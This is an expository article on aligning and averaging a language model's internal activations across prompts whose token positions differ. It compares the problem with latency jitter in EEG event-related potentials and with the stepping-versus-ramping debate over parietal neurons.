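# Comparing a network's internal computation across inputs with different timing and structure

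## What is being compared, and why do the inputs not line up?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network turns its input into its output, step by step. Researchers record the numbers that a language model computes along the way, and change some of them to find out which ones matter. They usually run the model on hundreds of texts that pose the same task and pool the results, so they have to choose which moment in one run corresponds to which moment in another. Electrophysiologists, who record the electrical activity of the brain, have dealt with the same choice for decades, because the brain's delay in responding to the same stimulus varies.

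Two prompts from *Interpretability in the Wild* illustrate the problem. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) gave prompts, which are unfinished texts, to the language model GPT-2 small. In one prompt, the right continuation is "Mary", the name that occurs only once: "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". They called the task indirect object identification and built their prompts from 15 templates, which are sentence frames with slots for names, places and objects. One template produces a longer wording of almost the same scene: "Then, Mary and John were thinking about going to the store. John wanted to give a drink to".

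A language model receives text as a row of tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Counting from the first word, the two prompts run like this:

| Token | Short prompt | Long prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | John (first mention) | and |
| 5 | went | John (first mention) |
| 10 | **John (second mention)** | **to** |
| 14 | to (last token) | John (second mention) |
| 20 | – | to (last token) |

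Token 10 of the short prompt is the second "John", the repeated name that the whole task depends on, but token 10 of the long prompt is the "to" in "going to the store". Counting backwards from the end doesn't line the prompts up either, because the second "John" is four tokens before the final token in the short prompt and six before it in the long one.

Most researchers avoid the difficulty by choosing prompts that match. TransformerLens' *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a tutorial for a software library that many of them use, calls tokens "a massive headache" and advises picking prompts with equal numbers of them. This works for a demonstration, but it restricts the findings to sentences built to match. The tutorial's task remains a standard test bed, and *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses it partly because its prompts vary along controlled dimensions.

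### Inside the model

GPT-2 small is a transformer, the design behind most current language models. It keeps a list of numbers for every token and updates each list twelve times, once per layer. Researchers call this running list the residual stream. Each layer adds its results to what is already there:

$$x_{i+1} = x_i + \sum_j h_{i,j} + m_i$$

Here $x_i$ is the residual stream that enters layer $i$, $h_{i,j}$ is the output of attention head $j$ in that layer, and $m_i$ is the output of the layer's feed-forward block, which works on each token separately. Attention heads move information between tokens. At each token, a head assigns weights to that token and the ones before it, then adds a transformed copy of the information at the high-weight tokens to the residual stream. To "attend" to a token is to give it a high weight. GPT-2 small has 12 heads per layer, 144 in all. After the last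 layer, the model converts the residual stream at the final token into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. An activation is any of these intermediate results, meaning the numbers that a component produces at a given layer and token position.

The logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John" measures how well the model does the task. Wang and colleagues found an average difference of 3.56 over 100,000 prompts, which makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. They traced most of this difference to a few steps. In the short prompt, some heads at token 10 attend back to the first "John" and write a signal that the name has occurred before and where it occurred. Other heads move that signal to token 14. A last group of heads, also at token 14, copies names to the output, and the signal makes these heads attend less to "John", so they copy "Mary". In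 the long prompt, the same steps would have to happen at tokens 14 and 20.

Attention patterns alone do not establish such a chain. The main causal test is activation patching, in which a researcher replaces an activation in one run with its value from another and measures how the output changes. Suppose the second prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", where the right answer is "John". The researcher runs the model on both prompts, then reruns the original with one head's output at token 10 replaced by its output from the second prompt. If the logit difference collapses, that head carried information about the repeated name at that token. The swap makes sense because the two prompts match token for token. Between the short and the long prompt, the same swap at token 10 would overwrite the state of a repeated name with the state of a preposition. The output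 might well change, but that would not be evidence about what the head does.

Patching every connection separately takes a great many runs. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, build on a standard shortcut that estimates the effect from a gradient:

$$g(e) = M_{e \leftarrow x'}(x) - M(x) \;\approx\; \big(z_u(x') - z_u(x)\big) \cdot \frac{\partial M(x)}{\partial a_v}$$

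The middle expression is the exact effect of patching the connection $e$, which runs from component $u$ to component $v$. It equals the metric $M$ (say, the logit difference) on prompt $x$ with the connection's value taken from prompt $x'$, minus the metric on $x$ without the patch. The right-hand side approximates this effect with an attribution score, which is the change in $z_u$, the output of $u$, multiplied by the slope of the metric at $a_v$, the input of $v$. The approximation treats a curved function as a straight line, so it holds only for small changes. TransformerLens rates it good for the outputs of single heads and bad for the whole residual stream.

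The components and connections with strong effects make up a circuit, the part of the network that researchers consider responsible for a task. To check a circuit, they ablate everything outside it, replacing those activations with a neutral value, and measure the share of the behaviour that remains, called the circuit's faithfulness. Wang and colleagues found a circuit of 26 heads that keeps 87% of the full model's logit difference. Haklay and colleagues call this kind of ratio soft faithfulness and add a stricter test, hard faithfulness, which requires the circuit and the full model to produce the same final token.

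The mismatch between prompts also affects this measurement. The neutral value in *Interpretability in the Wild* is the mean activation over sentences with three unrelated names. The grammatical role of a given token position changes from one prompt template to the next, so Wang and colleagues could not average each position across all their prompts. They computed a separate mean for each template, and used only names, places and objects that are one token long.

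### Inside the recording

An electroencephalogram (EEG) is a record of voltage at electrodes on the scalp, typically sampled 250 to 1,000 times per second. In a typical experiment, a person sees or hears a stimulus many times, and each repetition is called a trial. The experimenter picks an anchor event, such as the onset of a word, and cuts out the surrounding stretch of recording, called an epoch. *A Low-Rank Space Captures Linear Alignment Between LLM and Human Neural Activity* (2026), which compares language models with recordings from electrodes inside the skull, uses epochs that run from two seconds before a word's onset to two seconds after it. Each epoch ends up as 128 samples, one every 31.25 milliseconds, and the timing restarts with each word.

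The average of many such epochs is an event-related potential (ERP). A single epoch seldom shows the response to the stimulus, because the rest of the brain goes on working and its activity swamps the signal. Averaging helps for a simple reason. Write the recording on trial $k$, at time $t$ after the anchor event, as a response that is the same every time plus noise that is not:

$$x_k(t) = s(t) + n_k(t)$$

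The mean over $N$ trials is $s(t)$ plus the mean of the noise. If the noise has zero mean, variance $\sigma^2$ and no correlation from trial to trial, the variance of its mean is $\sigma^2/N$, and its typical size is

$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{N}}$$

Averaging a hundred trials therefore cuts the noise to one tenth. If a response is 5 microvolts and the noise is 20 microvolts, the response is invisible on one trial. After a hundred trials, the noise is down to 2 microvolts and the response stands out. Halving that noise to 1 microvolt takes four hundred trials.

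The formula depends heavily on its assumptions. If the noise on any two trials has even a slight correlation $\rho$, the variance of the mean becomes $\sigma^2\,(1 + (N-1)\rho)/N$, which never falls below $\rho\sigma^2$ however many trials one adds. For the same reason, averaging does not remove blinks that regularly follow the stimulus. The formula also assumes that $s(t)$ has the same shape and the same latency (the delay between the anchor event and the response) on every trial. Real latencies vary, and this jitter blurs the average.

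Some brain responses are regular enough to have names. The N400 is a negative deflection about 400 milliseconds after a word that does not fit its sentence, and the P300 is a positive deflection that follows stimuli relevant to the person's task. *What Are We Actually Decoding?* (2026) cites both as examples of the rule that a brain response has meaning only relative to an external event.

### How far the comparison goes

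A trial corresponds to one prompt run through the model, an electrode to a component such as an attention head, and time after the anchor event to order in the computation. The ERP then corresponds to the activation of one component at one position, averaged over many prompts. Wang and colleagues used such averages for ablation. They explain, much as an electrophysiologist would explain an ERP, that averaging keeps what is constant across the sentences (the fact that a head outputs some name) and removes what varies (which name).

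The comparison first fails on noise. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) points out that artificial networks give researchers full, noise-free activity, whereas much of the statistical care in neuroscience goes into working with few, noisy samples. A hundred runs of GPT-2 small on the short prompt produce the same activations each time, so averaging them has no noise to reduce. Activations do differ between prompts, because of the names, the wording and the model's handling of both. Averaging across prompts shrinks this variation by the square-root rule, but the variation is part of the computation under study. Prompts are also not always independent of one another. Ugail and Howard (2026), in *Dynamical Systems Analysis Reveals Functional Regimes in Large Language Models*, recorded 15 generated texts per condition and called them trials, but drew the prompts with replacement from sets of ten.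 They warn that some of the apparent replication therefore comes from repeated prompts.

Time has no single counterpart in a network, which has at least three orderings: its layers, the tokens of the prompt, and the tokens it generates. Within a prompt, one activation can influence another only if the second is in a higher layer and at the same token or a later one. Layer 5 at token 10 and layer 7 at token 4 cannot influence each other, so it makes no sense to ask which comes first. Measurements timed in milliseconds, by contrast, can always be put in order. During generation, the network feeds each new token back in at the bottom layer, so the top layer at one token does precede the bottom layer at the next. An experiment by Ugail and Howard depends on this. They damaged the top four of the 24 layers in GPT-2 medium but recorded only from lower ones, so the damage could affect their recordings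 only through the generated text.

Researchers have used different orderings as time. *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning* (2026) defines separate measures for change from layer to layer and change from one generated token to the next. *The Geometry of Thought* (2026) counts time in generated tokens, starting from an "anchor state" at the last token of the prompt, which serves as an anchor event.

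Researchers can also run experiments on a network that they can't run on a brain. They can rerun it exactly, including by feeding a finished text back through the model to recover every state that went with it, and they can intervene at any point. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes this level of access and control as impossible in biological systems. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) lists direct editing as one of the main points on which the analogy with the brain can mislead, though it notes that models behind a commercial interface are less open. Intervening can also make a network do the task by a route that the intact network did not use. When Wang and colleagues removed all the heads that normally copy the name, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over.

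So the electrophysiologist's main reason for averaging mostly doesn't apply to a network. We can look at the short prompt alone to see what GPT-2 small does with it. But we still have to match moments between the two prompts, as the electrophysiologist does across trials, to tell whether the model does the same thing with the long one.

### Three ways in which inputs can differ

**The same step at another place.** The running pair is probably an example of this. If the same heads detect the repeated name at token 10 in one prompt and token 14 in the other, only the position differs. Wang and colleagues have some evidence that position matters little. When they patched in signals from sentences with longer openings, which shifted everything to the right, the logit difference went from 3.56 to 3.57. But they kept the distance between the two mentions of the repeated name constant, and they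 suspect that the heads encode this distance. In the running pair it grows from six tokens to nine, so the test does not quite cover that case. The same step can also happen at an earlier layer for one prompt than for another.

**The same steps in another order.** One of the 15 prompt templates puts the place and the object early: "The store Mary and John went to had a drink. John gave it to". Shifting or stretching can't turn this into the short prompt, because both keep the order of events. The difference may matter little for this task, since the store isn't needed to find the name. It matters more when a model writes out its reasoning, because one solution may work out the price before the quantity and another may do the reverse. Haklay and colleagues match prompts by the roles of their parts, but their method requires the parts to come in a fixed order. In a footnote, they leave other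 orders to future work.

**Different steps.** Inserting "Mary had a good day" between the two halves of the scene makes both names occur twice, so discarding the repeated name no longer works. On prompts like this, Wang and colleagues saw the logit difference drop from 3.55 to 1.23, and the model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. A control with an equally long insertion that repeated "John" instead gave 3.64, so length did not cause the drop. Some heads now also attended to the second "Mary", which they did not do on ordinary prompts. Wang and colleagues say that they do not fully understand the mechanism. Looking for corresponding positions in the two kinds of prompt assumes that the model performs corresponding steps on both, which it may not.

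Models trained to reason tend to write more on harder problems. Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo (2026) point out in *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* that you can't tell from length alone whether such a model takes more steps or follows a different path. Length by itself also changes the statistics of the path, so the researchers had to correct for it before comparing anything else.

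### Who has made the comparison before

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published work applying ERP latency methods to the internal states of a language model. These methods estimate how late the response came in each trial, and they work under good conditions. *Estimating the Event-Related Potential from Few EEG Trials* (2025) tested two of them, one from 1967 and one from 2014, on 50 simulated trials in which the main peak fell anywhere between 300 and 500 milliseconds. Both recovered the true latencies to within about 6 milliseconds.

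Much existing work correlates EEG with the layers of a model. *Exploring Similarity Between Neural and LLM Trajectories in Language Processing* (Xiao, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compares 16 language models with recordings from people reading English and Chinese, and matches the N400 to the middle and upper layers. *LLMs Electrified* uses a German ERP experiment to relate the N400 and a later response, the P600, to early and deep layers. *Do Models Hear Like Us?* (2026) resamples EEG onto the time axis of models that process speech, and finds the closest match 250 to 500 milliseconds into the response. All three studies measure whether a model resembles a brain, which is a different question from whether two runs of one model resemble each other once they are properly aligned.

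Two studies come closer by applying methods from electrophysiology to the network itself. In *In Machina N400*, Zacharopoulos and Kyriakoglou (2025) looked for an N400 in the 32 layers of the model Phi-2, using layers in place of milliseconds. Half of their 1,520 sentences ended absurdly ("The baker near the school bakes sunlight"). A simple classifier distinguished these from the sensible sentences above chance at layers 18 to 30, and performed best at layer 22. The significance test came from EEG research. But every sentence had the same frame, with any oddity in the last word, which removed most of the jitter in advance. The result is also a single curve for the whole set, so we don't know whether the oddity registers at layer 19 in one sentence and at layer 25 in another. Ugail and Howard treated generated tokens as time and prepared their data like EEG data, but they never averaged around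 an event. They caution that tokens do not translate into a physiological sampling rate.

He, Xiong and colleagues (2026) come closest to realignment in *Rethinking Reasoning Paths as Phase-Structured Trajectories*, though they cite no ERP work. "Step 2" may be the setup in one written solution and the main calculation in another, so they placed each step by its relative progress through the solution. With five phases, the steps of a three-step solution go to phases 1, 3 and 5. When they grouped the model's internal states by step number, the states clustered poorly, scoring 0.36 on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement between clusters and labels. The score was 0.53 when they grouped by phase. However, the first score mixes different questions while the second holds the question fixed, which would probably raise the score by itself.

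He and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of position in another experiment. They trained one classifier on the third step of each solution and another on the step nearest to 80% progress, then tested how well each could tell right solutions from wrong ones to the same question. The classifier trained at 80% progress did better in 11 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark, often narrowly. But that step is usually closer to the answer than the third step, and they also found that later states separate right from wrong more easily, so some of the advantage may come from using a later state.

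## What does an average hide when the timing varies?

An average over trials describes the response well only if the response comes at the same time on every trial. Williams, Poole and colleagues (2020) demonstrate this in *Discovering Precise Temporal Patterns in Large-Scale Neural Recordings* with 100 simulated trials of one noisy neuron. With the trials lined up, the average recovered the neuron's response. After they shifted each trial by a random amount, the average no longer gave a useful description, although the response itself had not changed.

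### The arithmetic of blur

Suppose that the response has the same shape $s(t)$ on every trial but arrives with a latency $\tau_k$ that varies. The recording on trial $k$ is then $s(t-\tau_k)$ plus noise. Averaging over many trials removes the noise and leaves the mean of the shifted copies. If $p(\tau)$ is the probability of latency $\tau$, that mean is

$$\bar{x}(t) = \int p(\tau)\, s(t-\tau)\, d\tau$$

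Averaging responses whose timing varies is a convolution: it places a copy of the waveform at every possible latency, scales each copy by how often that latency occurs, and adds them up. If a short response comes at 300 milliseconds on half the trials and at 500 on the other half, the average has two humps of half the true height, while each trial has only one hump at full height. Averaging more trials shrinks the noise in proportion to one over the square root of their number, but it doesn't remove the blur, so the average still converges on the wrong shape.

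To see which parts of a waveform survive, treat it as a sum of sine waves. Delaying a wave of frequency $f$ by $\tau$ rotates its phase by $2\pi f\tau$, and waves with different phases partly cancel when one adds them. If the latencies follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with standard deviation $\sigma_\tau$, the average multiplies the size of each wave by

$$A(f) = e^{-2\pi^2 \sigma_\tau^2 f^2}$$

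| Frequency | 10 ms of jitter | 20 ms of jitter | 50 ms of jitter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 Hz | 99% | 97% | 82% |
| 5 Hz | 95% | 82% | 29% |
| 10 Hz | 82% | 45% | under 1% |
| 20 Hz | 45% | 4% | 0% |

With 20 milliseconds of jitter, a 10 Hz wave keeps about 45% of its size and a 2 Hz wave keeps 97%. Jitter therefore acts as a filter that weakens fast changes more than slow ones. Weindel, Borst and Bürki (2026) write in *Modeling single-trial event-related potentials using hidden multivariate patterns* that at best the ERP comes out too smooth, and at worst it misses neural events entirely.

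Other latency distributions can remove a wave from the average or invert it. If latencies are spread evenly over exactly one cycle, the wave disappears. If they are spread evenly over one and a half cycles, the wave appears upside down at about a fifth of its size. For example, a 10 Hz wave with latencies spread evenly over 150 milliseconds would show a trough in the average where a typical trial has a peak.

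Many ERP components look more like a single hump than a wave. Take a Gaussian pulse with a standard deviation of $w$. Convolving it with Gaussian jitter gives another Gaussian whose variance is the sum of the two, so the pulse gets wider. Its area stays the same, which means that its peak has to drop to a fraction

$$\frac{w}{\sqrt{w^2+\sigma_\tau^2}}$$

of its true height. For a pulse 50 milliseconds wide and 50 milliseconds of jitter, that is 71%. Since the area doesn't change, a researcher can avoid this particular loss by measuring the mean voltage over a window wide enough to contain the response on every trial. But a window that wide may also take in neighbouring responses.

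All of this assumes that the response has the same size and shape whenever it occurs. If later responses are also weaker, the early ones contribute more to the average, so it will peak earlier than the typical latency.

### Strength, overlap and duration

This loss of height can mislead a comparison between two groups. Suppose both groups produce the same 50-millisecond pulse, with 20 milliseconds of jitter in the first and 80 in the second. Their averages peak at 93% and 53% of the true height. The second group then seems to respond little more than half as strongly as the first, even though its pulses are equally strong and only vary more in timing.

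Murray, Ouyang and Donaldson (2019), in *Compensation of Trial-to-Trial Latency Jitter Reveals the Parietal Retrieval Success Effect*, give an example from schizophrenia research. Patients tend to have smaller P300s than healthy people, but their reaction times also vary more, so jitter could account for some of the difference. They suspected a similar problem in studies of memory and ageing. Successful recollection usually comes with a positive voltage shift over the parietal scalp, towards the back of the head, but studies of older adults had found this shift only some of the time.

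To test this, they analysed EEG from 21 people in their sixties and seventies who had learned words paired with places on a circle. At test, each person saw a word and tried to click on its place. They compared the voltage 500 to 800 milliseconds after the word with the voltage on trials where the answer was more than 90 degrees off. In ordinary averages, the shift for the most accurate answers just missed significance (p = 0.07), and there was none for the less accurate ones. After they estimated and corrected for the latency on each trial, the first effect was significant and the second was borderline (p = 0.05). The group had seen the same pattern in younger adults. The evidence is modest, because both results only crossed the significance threshold, and a correction that matches trials to a common shape can enlarge effects by itself. In its favour, guesses showed no effect before or after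 the correction.

Jitter can also merge events that are separate on every trial. Two equal Gaussian pulses show up as two peaks only if they are more than two standard deviations apart. Pulses with a standard deviation of 30 milliseconds are therefore distinct when they are 100 milliseconds apart. Jitter with a standard deviation of 50 milliseconds widens each pulse in the average to a standard deviation of 58 milliseconds. The pulses would then need to be about 117 milliseconds apart, so the average shows a single broad hump. If one pulse is positive and the other negative, they partly cancel.

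Spacing this tight is realistic. Weindel and colleagues (2025), in *Decision-making components and times revealed by the single-trial electroencephalogram*, recorded 26 people as they judged which of two striped patches had the higher contrast. They used a model that lets the timing differ on each trial and found five successive events between stimulus and response. The interval before the last two events varied a great deal, but those two events came roughly 80 to 100 milliseconds apart.

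The third misreading is to mistake a brief burst for sustained firing. A neuron might fire at 50 spikes per second for a tenth of a second, at a random moment within a one-second delay, and otherwise stay silent. Its average over trials would be a flat 5 spikes per second, the same as that of a neuron firing steadily at that rate. The difference matters for theories of working memory because holding an item in mind through constant firing would take a different mechanism from refreshing it in short bursts.

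The variation between trials can separate the two cases, but keeping only the average discards it. In a single tenth of a second, both neurons produce half a spike on average. If the steady neuron's spikes are otherwise random, the variance of its count is also 0.5. The bursting neuron produces about five spikes on one trial in ten and none on the rest, which gives a variance of 2.75.

### Steps or ramps in the parietal cortex

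An abrupt change looks gradual in an average across trials if its timing varies. Suppose a neuron jumps from a low to a high firing rate once per trial. The average rises from the low rate to the high rate in proportion to the share of trials in which the jump has already happened. If the jump times are spread evenly between 200 and 700 milliseconds, the average rises in a straight line over that half second.

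Neuroscientists have argued for more than a decade over a ramp of this kind in the lateral intraparietal area (LIP), a part of the monkey brain that helps direct eye movements. In the standard experiment, a monkey watches a cloud of dots, many of them moving at random, and judges their overall direction. It answers with a saccade, a quick eye movement, to one of two targets. Each LIP neuron responds to targets in one part of the visual field. While the monkey decides, the neuron's average firing rate climbs if the monkey is going to choose the target there, and it climbs faster when the motion is clearer. In the usual explanation, called drift-diffusion, the neuron adds up noisy evidence until the total reaches a bound and the decision ends. If this is right, the firing rate on a single trial should follow a random walk with a trend.

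Latimer, Yates and colleagues (2015), in *Single-trial spike trains in parietal cortex reveal discrete steps during decision-making*, asked whether the ramp comes from averaging. They fitted two models to the spikes of each of 40 LIP neurons whose average firing rates ramped. In the ramping model, the firing rate follows a random walk with a trend until it hits an upper bound. In the stepping model, the rate starts at an intermediate level and jumps once, up or down, at a random time. They fitted both models without using the monkey's choices, and compared them using a score that rewards a good fit and penalises flexibility.

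The stepping model did better than the ramping model for 31 of the 40 neurons. By the usual standard, the evidence for steps was strong in 25 neurons and the evidence for ramps was strong in 6. The average firing rates alone could hardly have distinguished the models, since the stepping model explained 94% of their variance and the ramping model 78%. The difference was clearer in the variability between trials, where the stepping model explained 40% of the variance and the ramping model did worse than a flat line. When the researchers lined up the trials by the estimated time of the step, firing was nearly constant before and after it, but they cautioned that this result does not rule out ramps.

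Shadlen, Kiani and colleagues (2016), in *Comment on "Single-trial spike trains in parietal cortex"*, rejected the conclusion. They based part of their case on other experiments. In one, the monkey answers as soon as it is ready. If steps marked the end of the decision, aligning the trials to the answer should reveal an abrupt jump, but on slow trials the neurons don't stay in a neutral state until the end. In another, a series of shapes replaces the dots, and each shape counts for or against a target by a known amount. Firing changes by graded amounts with each shape. Later shapes change it as much as earlier ones, whereas a neuron that steps only once would usually have stepped by then.

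Their other objection is that the monkey could have started using the dots' motion at a different moment on each trial. The dots moved for 500 to 1,000 milliseconds, but the monkey's accuracy suggests it used only about 70 to 310 milliseconds of that. The stepping model could place its jump at any time, while the ramping model had to begin at a fixed time. A short ramp that started at random moments would therefore have looked more like a step in this comparison.

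In *Response to Comment on "single-trial spike trains in parietal cortex"*, Latimer, Yates and colleagues (2016) replied that the critics were attacking claims the original paper had not made. They had found that stepping described the spikes of most neurons better than the standard diffusion model did, and they argued that other tasks and extended models had no bearing on that finding. This is a fair defence of the statistics, but it leaves the larger question open, since a better ramping model might have described the spikes better than stepping did.

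Zylberberg and Shadlen (2016), in *Cause for pause before leaping to conclusions about stepping*, found a fault in the ramping model. When the evidence favours the other target, a real neuron's firing drops and then levels off at around 10 spikes per second. The ramping model had a ceiling but no floor, so its rate kept falling towards zero, and every late spike worsened the model's fit. The stepping model could set its low state to 10. To measure the bias, they simulated neurons that followed the ramping model and ran the original code on them. It identified all but one data set correctly. When they added a constant 10 spikes per second to the same simulated rates, the code strongly favoured stepping, even though every trial was still a random walk.

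The real neurons fitted this diagnosis. Five of the nine whose low state was under 2 spikes per second favoured ramping, compared with only four of the other 31. Zylberberg and Shadlen also removed late spikes from 16 neurons recorded in the version of the task where the monkey answers when ready, and the number that favoured ramping rose from four to eight. They did not build a corrected model, so their result weakened the case for steps more directly than it supported ramps.

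Zoltowski and colleagues (2019) extended both models in *Discrete Stepping and Nonlinear Ramping Dynamics Underlie Spiking Responses of LIP Neurons*. With a more realistic account of the randomness of spikes, stepping was still the better fit for more neurons. But once the ramping model had a baseline above zero and a curve that compresses high rates, it accounted for roughly as many neurons as the stepping model. For many of these neurons, the fitted random walk was so erratic that it is hard to tell from a series of jumps. They concluded that the two categories may be less distinct than their names suggest.

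New electrodes later let researchers record many neurons at once, so they could pool over neurons within one trial instead of over trials. Steinemann, Stine and colleagues (2024), in *Direct observation of the neural computations underlying a single decision*, recorded between 54 and 203 LIP neurons at a time in two monkeys, over eight sessions and 17,826 trials. They reduced each trial to one signal, a weighted sum of the neurons' activity. This signal rose and fell irregularly, and its spread across trials grew over time roughly as it would for a random walk. On trials where the monkey took at least 670 milliseconds to answer, the signal in the first few hundred milliseconds already predicted both the choice and the response time. Earlier samples of the signal added much less to the prediction once a later sample was included, as one would expect if the later value already contains the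 earlier evidence.

This is good evidence that the population as a whole accumulates evidence gradually on a single trial. We can infer less from it about single neurons, because a sum over neurons hides differences between them just as an average over trials hides differences between trials. Latimer and colleagues pointed out in 2015 that a population could ramp because its neurons step at different times. *Transitions in dynamical regime and neural mode during perceptual decisions* (2025) uses a model that allows both gradual and sudden change. Its neurons track the evidence gradually, and when the total reaches the bound, they all switch at once to a second code for the finished decision.

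In *Behavioral demands organize a decision process into distinct yet coordinated neural representations* (So, Zylberberg and Shadlen, 2026), monkeys used one eye movement to report that they had decided and a later one to report what they had decided. Across 3,566 LIP neurons, the two reports relied on largely separate groups of cells. A ramp in LIP may therefore track when the decision ends, what the animal chooses, or both, depending on how the animal has to answer.

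As of late 2026, the evidence favours gradual accumulation at the population level. For single neurons, the best published comparison supports gradual accumulation and stepping almost equally. Shadlen, one of the main critics of the stepping account, is also the senior author of both large recording studies.

### The same arithmetic in a network

Averaging works the same way for a network as for a recording, with token positions and layers in place of milliseconds. Suppose a feature such as "this name has occurred before" has a strength of 10 at one token of each prompt and 0 at all the others. That token is at position 8 in a fifth of the prompts, position 9 in another fifth, and so on up to position 12. Averaging across prompts at each position gives 2 at all five positions. Every prompt has a strong signal at one token, but the average looks like a weak signal across five. This combines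 two of the misreadings above, since the signal appears both weaker and longer than it is.

Averaging preserves the total, as it preserved the pulse's area, because five positions with 2 each still add up to 10. The variation between prompts again distinguishes the moving signal from a steady one. A steady signal of 2 has a standard deviation of zero. The moving signal is 10 in a fifth of the prompts and 0 in the rest, so its standard deviation at each position is 4.

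Averaging can also make a sudden change across layers look gradual. If the right answer becomes readable abruptly on every prompt, but at layer 14 in a quarter of the prompts and at layers 16, 18 and 20 in the other three quarters respectively, the average climbs from layer 14 to layer 20, as if the network refined its answer gradually. The averaged curve in *In Machina N400* could hide such a mixture.

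The percentages for frequencies apply less directly to prompts, because they assume Gaussian latencies in continuous time, while prompts often differ by a few whole tokens. A feature that moves to another token may also change a little, since the network encodes position and each token has different words before it. The convolution is then only approximate.

However, a dispute like the one over LIP seems largely avoidable in a network. Latimer and his critics needed statistical models because researchers can infer so little about a neuron's underlying rate from its spikes on a single trial. Anyone with access to a network's activations can plot the feature for each prompt, without averaging, and see whether it jumps. They still need a way to read the feature out of the activations, and a poor readout could make a jump look like a slope or the reverse.

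### What interpretability uses averages for

Interpretability researchers still average across prompts, usually because they want to describe a task rather than a single prompt. They often use averages to compute a difference-of-means direction. They average the activations at a chosen layer and position over prompts that have some property, such as being true, and subtract the average over prompts that lack it. The result is a vector that they can treat as a direction in activation space. Adding it to the residual stream is supposed to push the model towards the property, and measuring how far an activation lies along it is supposed to detect the property.

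If the feature is at the chosen position in only a fifth of the prompts, the difference between the two sets' averages contains only a fifth of it. Other differences between the sets may not shrink by the same factor, which would change the direction of the result as well as its length. Suppose the prompts with the property happen to have a preposition at that position more often, which adds an unrelated difference of 3 at a right angle to the feature. With the prompts lined up, the feature contributes 10 and the estimated direction is about 17 degrees off. With the feature spread over five positions, it contributes 2 and the estimate is 56 degrees off, closer to the preposition direction than to the feature.

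Researchers often avoid this by using the last token of each prompt, where the model has to produce its answer. This gives every prompt a matching position, but it only works for information that has reached the last token by the chosen layer. Averaging over all the tokens of each prompt also removes the dependence on position, but it dilutes features that are active at only a few tokens. A feature with a value of 10 at one token and 0 at the other nineteen averages 0.5.

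Mean ablation replaces a component's activation with its average over many prompts. For the moving feature, the mean is 2 at each of the five positions. On a prompt that has the feature at position 10, ablation there leaves a fifth of the signal in place. On the other prompts, it inserts a signal of 2 at a token that had none. Either error can distort a circuit's measured faithfulness. Wang and colleagues guarded against this by computing a separate mean for each prompt template.

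A mean can also be a state that the network never enters. If a component outputs only 10 or 0 and its mean is 2, that mean is not a neutral value, because later layers may react to it in a way they never would on real text. If the stepping account is right, the averaged LIP neuron has the same problem, because it passes through intermediate firing rates that the real neuron skips.

Averaging also affects which components end up in a circuit. Researchers commonly compute an attribution score for each component or connection on every prompt, average the scores, and keep those with the highest averages. Averaging by position favours components that always act at the same position. For example, one head might have an effect of 10 at a token that falls equally often at each of five positions, while another has an effect of 3 that is always at the last token. Counted from the end of the prompt,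 the first head averages 2 at each of its positions and the second averages 3. A cut-off of 2.5 keeps the weaker head and drops the stronger one. In the task of Wang and colleagues, ranking by these averages could put the name-copying heads, which always work at the last token, above the heads that detect the repeated name, even if both mattered equally.

Summing the scores over all positions before averaging restores the first head's score of 10. But the sum doesn't show where a head acts, and scores of opposite sign cancel. A head that helps by 6 at one token and hurts by 6 at another would get a total of zero, the same as a head that does nothing.

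## From which event should time or position be counted?

Jitter depends on which event time is counted from. The timing of the same brain response can vary by 100 milliseconds relative to one event and hardly at all relative to another, so choosing a better anchor event can remove blur without further processing.

In most EEG experiments, researchers can count time from at least two events: the onset of the stimulus and the person's response, usually a button press. A stimulus-locked average lines up the trials at the stimulus, and a response-locked average lines up the same trials at the button press. Suppose a person presses the button 400, 500 and 600 milliseconds after the stimulus on three trials. On every trial, the visual areas produce a 10-microvolt pulse 100 milliseconds after the stimulus, and the motor areas produce another 50 milliseconds before the press. Each pulse lasts less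 than 100 milliseconds.

| | Visual pulse | Motor pulse |
|---|---|---|
| Stimulus-locked average | one peak of 10 µV, at 100 ms | three peaks of 3.3 µV, at 350, 450 and 550 ms |
| Response-locked average | three peaks of 3.3 µV, at −500, −400 and −300 ms | one peak of 10 µV, at −50 ms |

Each average shows one pulse correctly and splits the other into three small peaks, which would merge into a low hump with many trials. Comparing the two averages is therefore a simple way to test which event a pulse follows. If the pulse is sharper in the response-locked average, its timing is tied more closely to the action than to the stimulus.

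Some events have no fixed timing relative to either the stimulus or the response. In the contrast-judgement experiment of Weindel and colleagues, the first of the five events came about 35 milliseconds after the stimulus, and the last about 13 milliseconds before the response. Telling people to favour accuracy over speed changed each of these intervals by less than 2 milliseconds but lengthened the interval between the third and fourth events by about 175 milliseconds. Averaging across trials can therefore blur events in the middle of a trial, whether the trials are aligned to the stimulus or to the response, and researchers have to estimate the timing of these events trial by trial.

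Research on smell illustrates how much the choice of event can matter. An odour has little effect on an animal's receptors until the animal inhales, and the delay depends on where the animal is in its breathing cycle. Williams and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which measuring spike times from odour delivery instead of inhalation could make them look two to four times less precise. If a neuron's spikes vary by 10 milliseconds relative to inhalation, and inhalation varies independently by 30 milliseconds relative to delivery, the variances add, so the spikes vary by $\sqrt{10^2+30^2} \approx 32$ milliseconds relative to delivery, about three times as much.

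### Baselines and windows

EEG voltage drifts slowly, so researchers usually subtract the mean voltage over a baseline interval, often the moments just before the stimulus. This treats the interval as neutral. If the tail of an earlier brain response adds 2 microvolts there in one condition and nothing in the other, the subtraction lowers the whole waveform in the first condition by 2 microvolts and creates a difference that the stimulus did not cause. *Unfold* (Ehinger and Dimigen, 2019), which describes an EEG analysis toolbox, says this can happen in self-paced experiments and suggests separating the overlapping responses before subtracting the baseline. For a response-locked average, the time just before the button press would be an even worse baseline, because it contains brain activity that prepares the movement.

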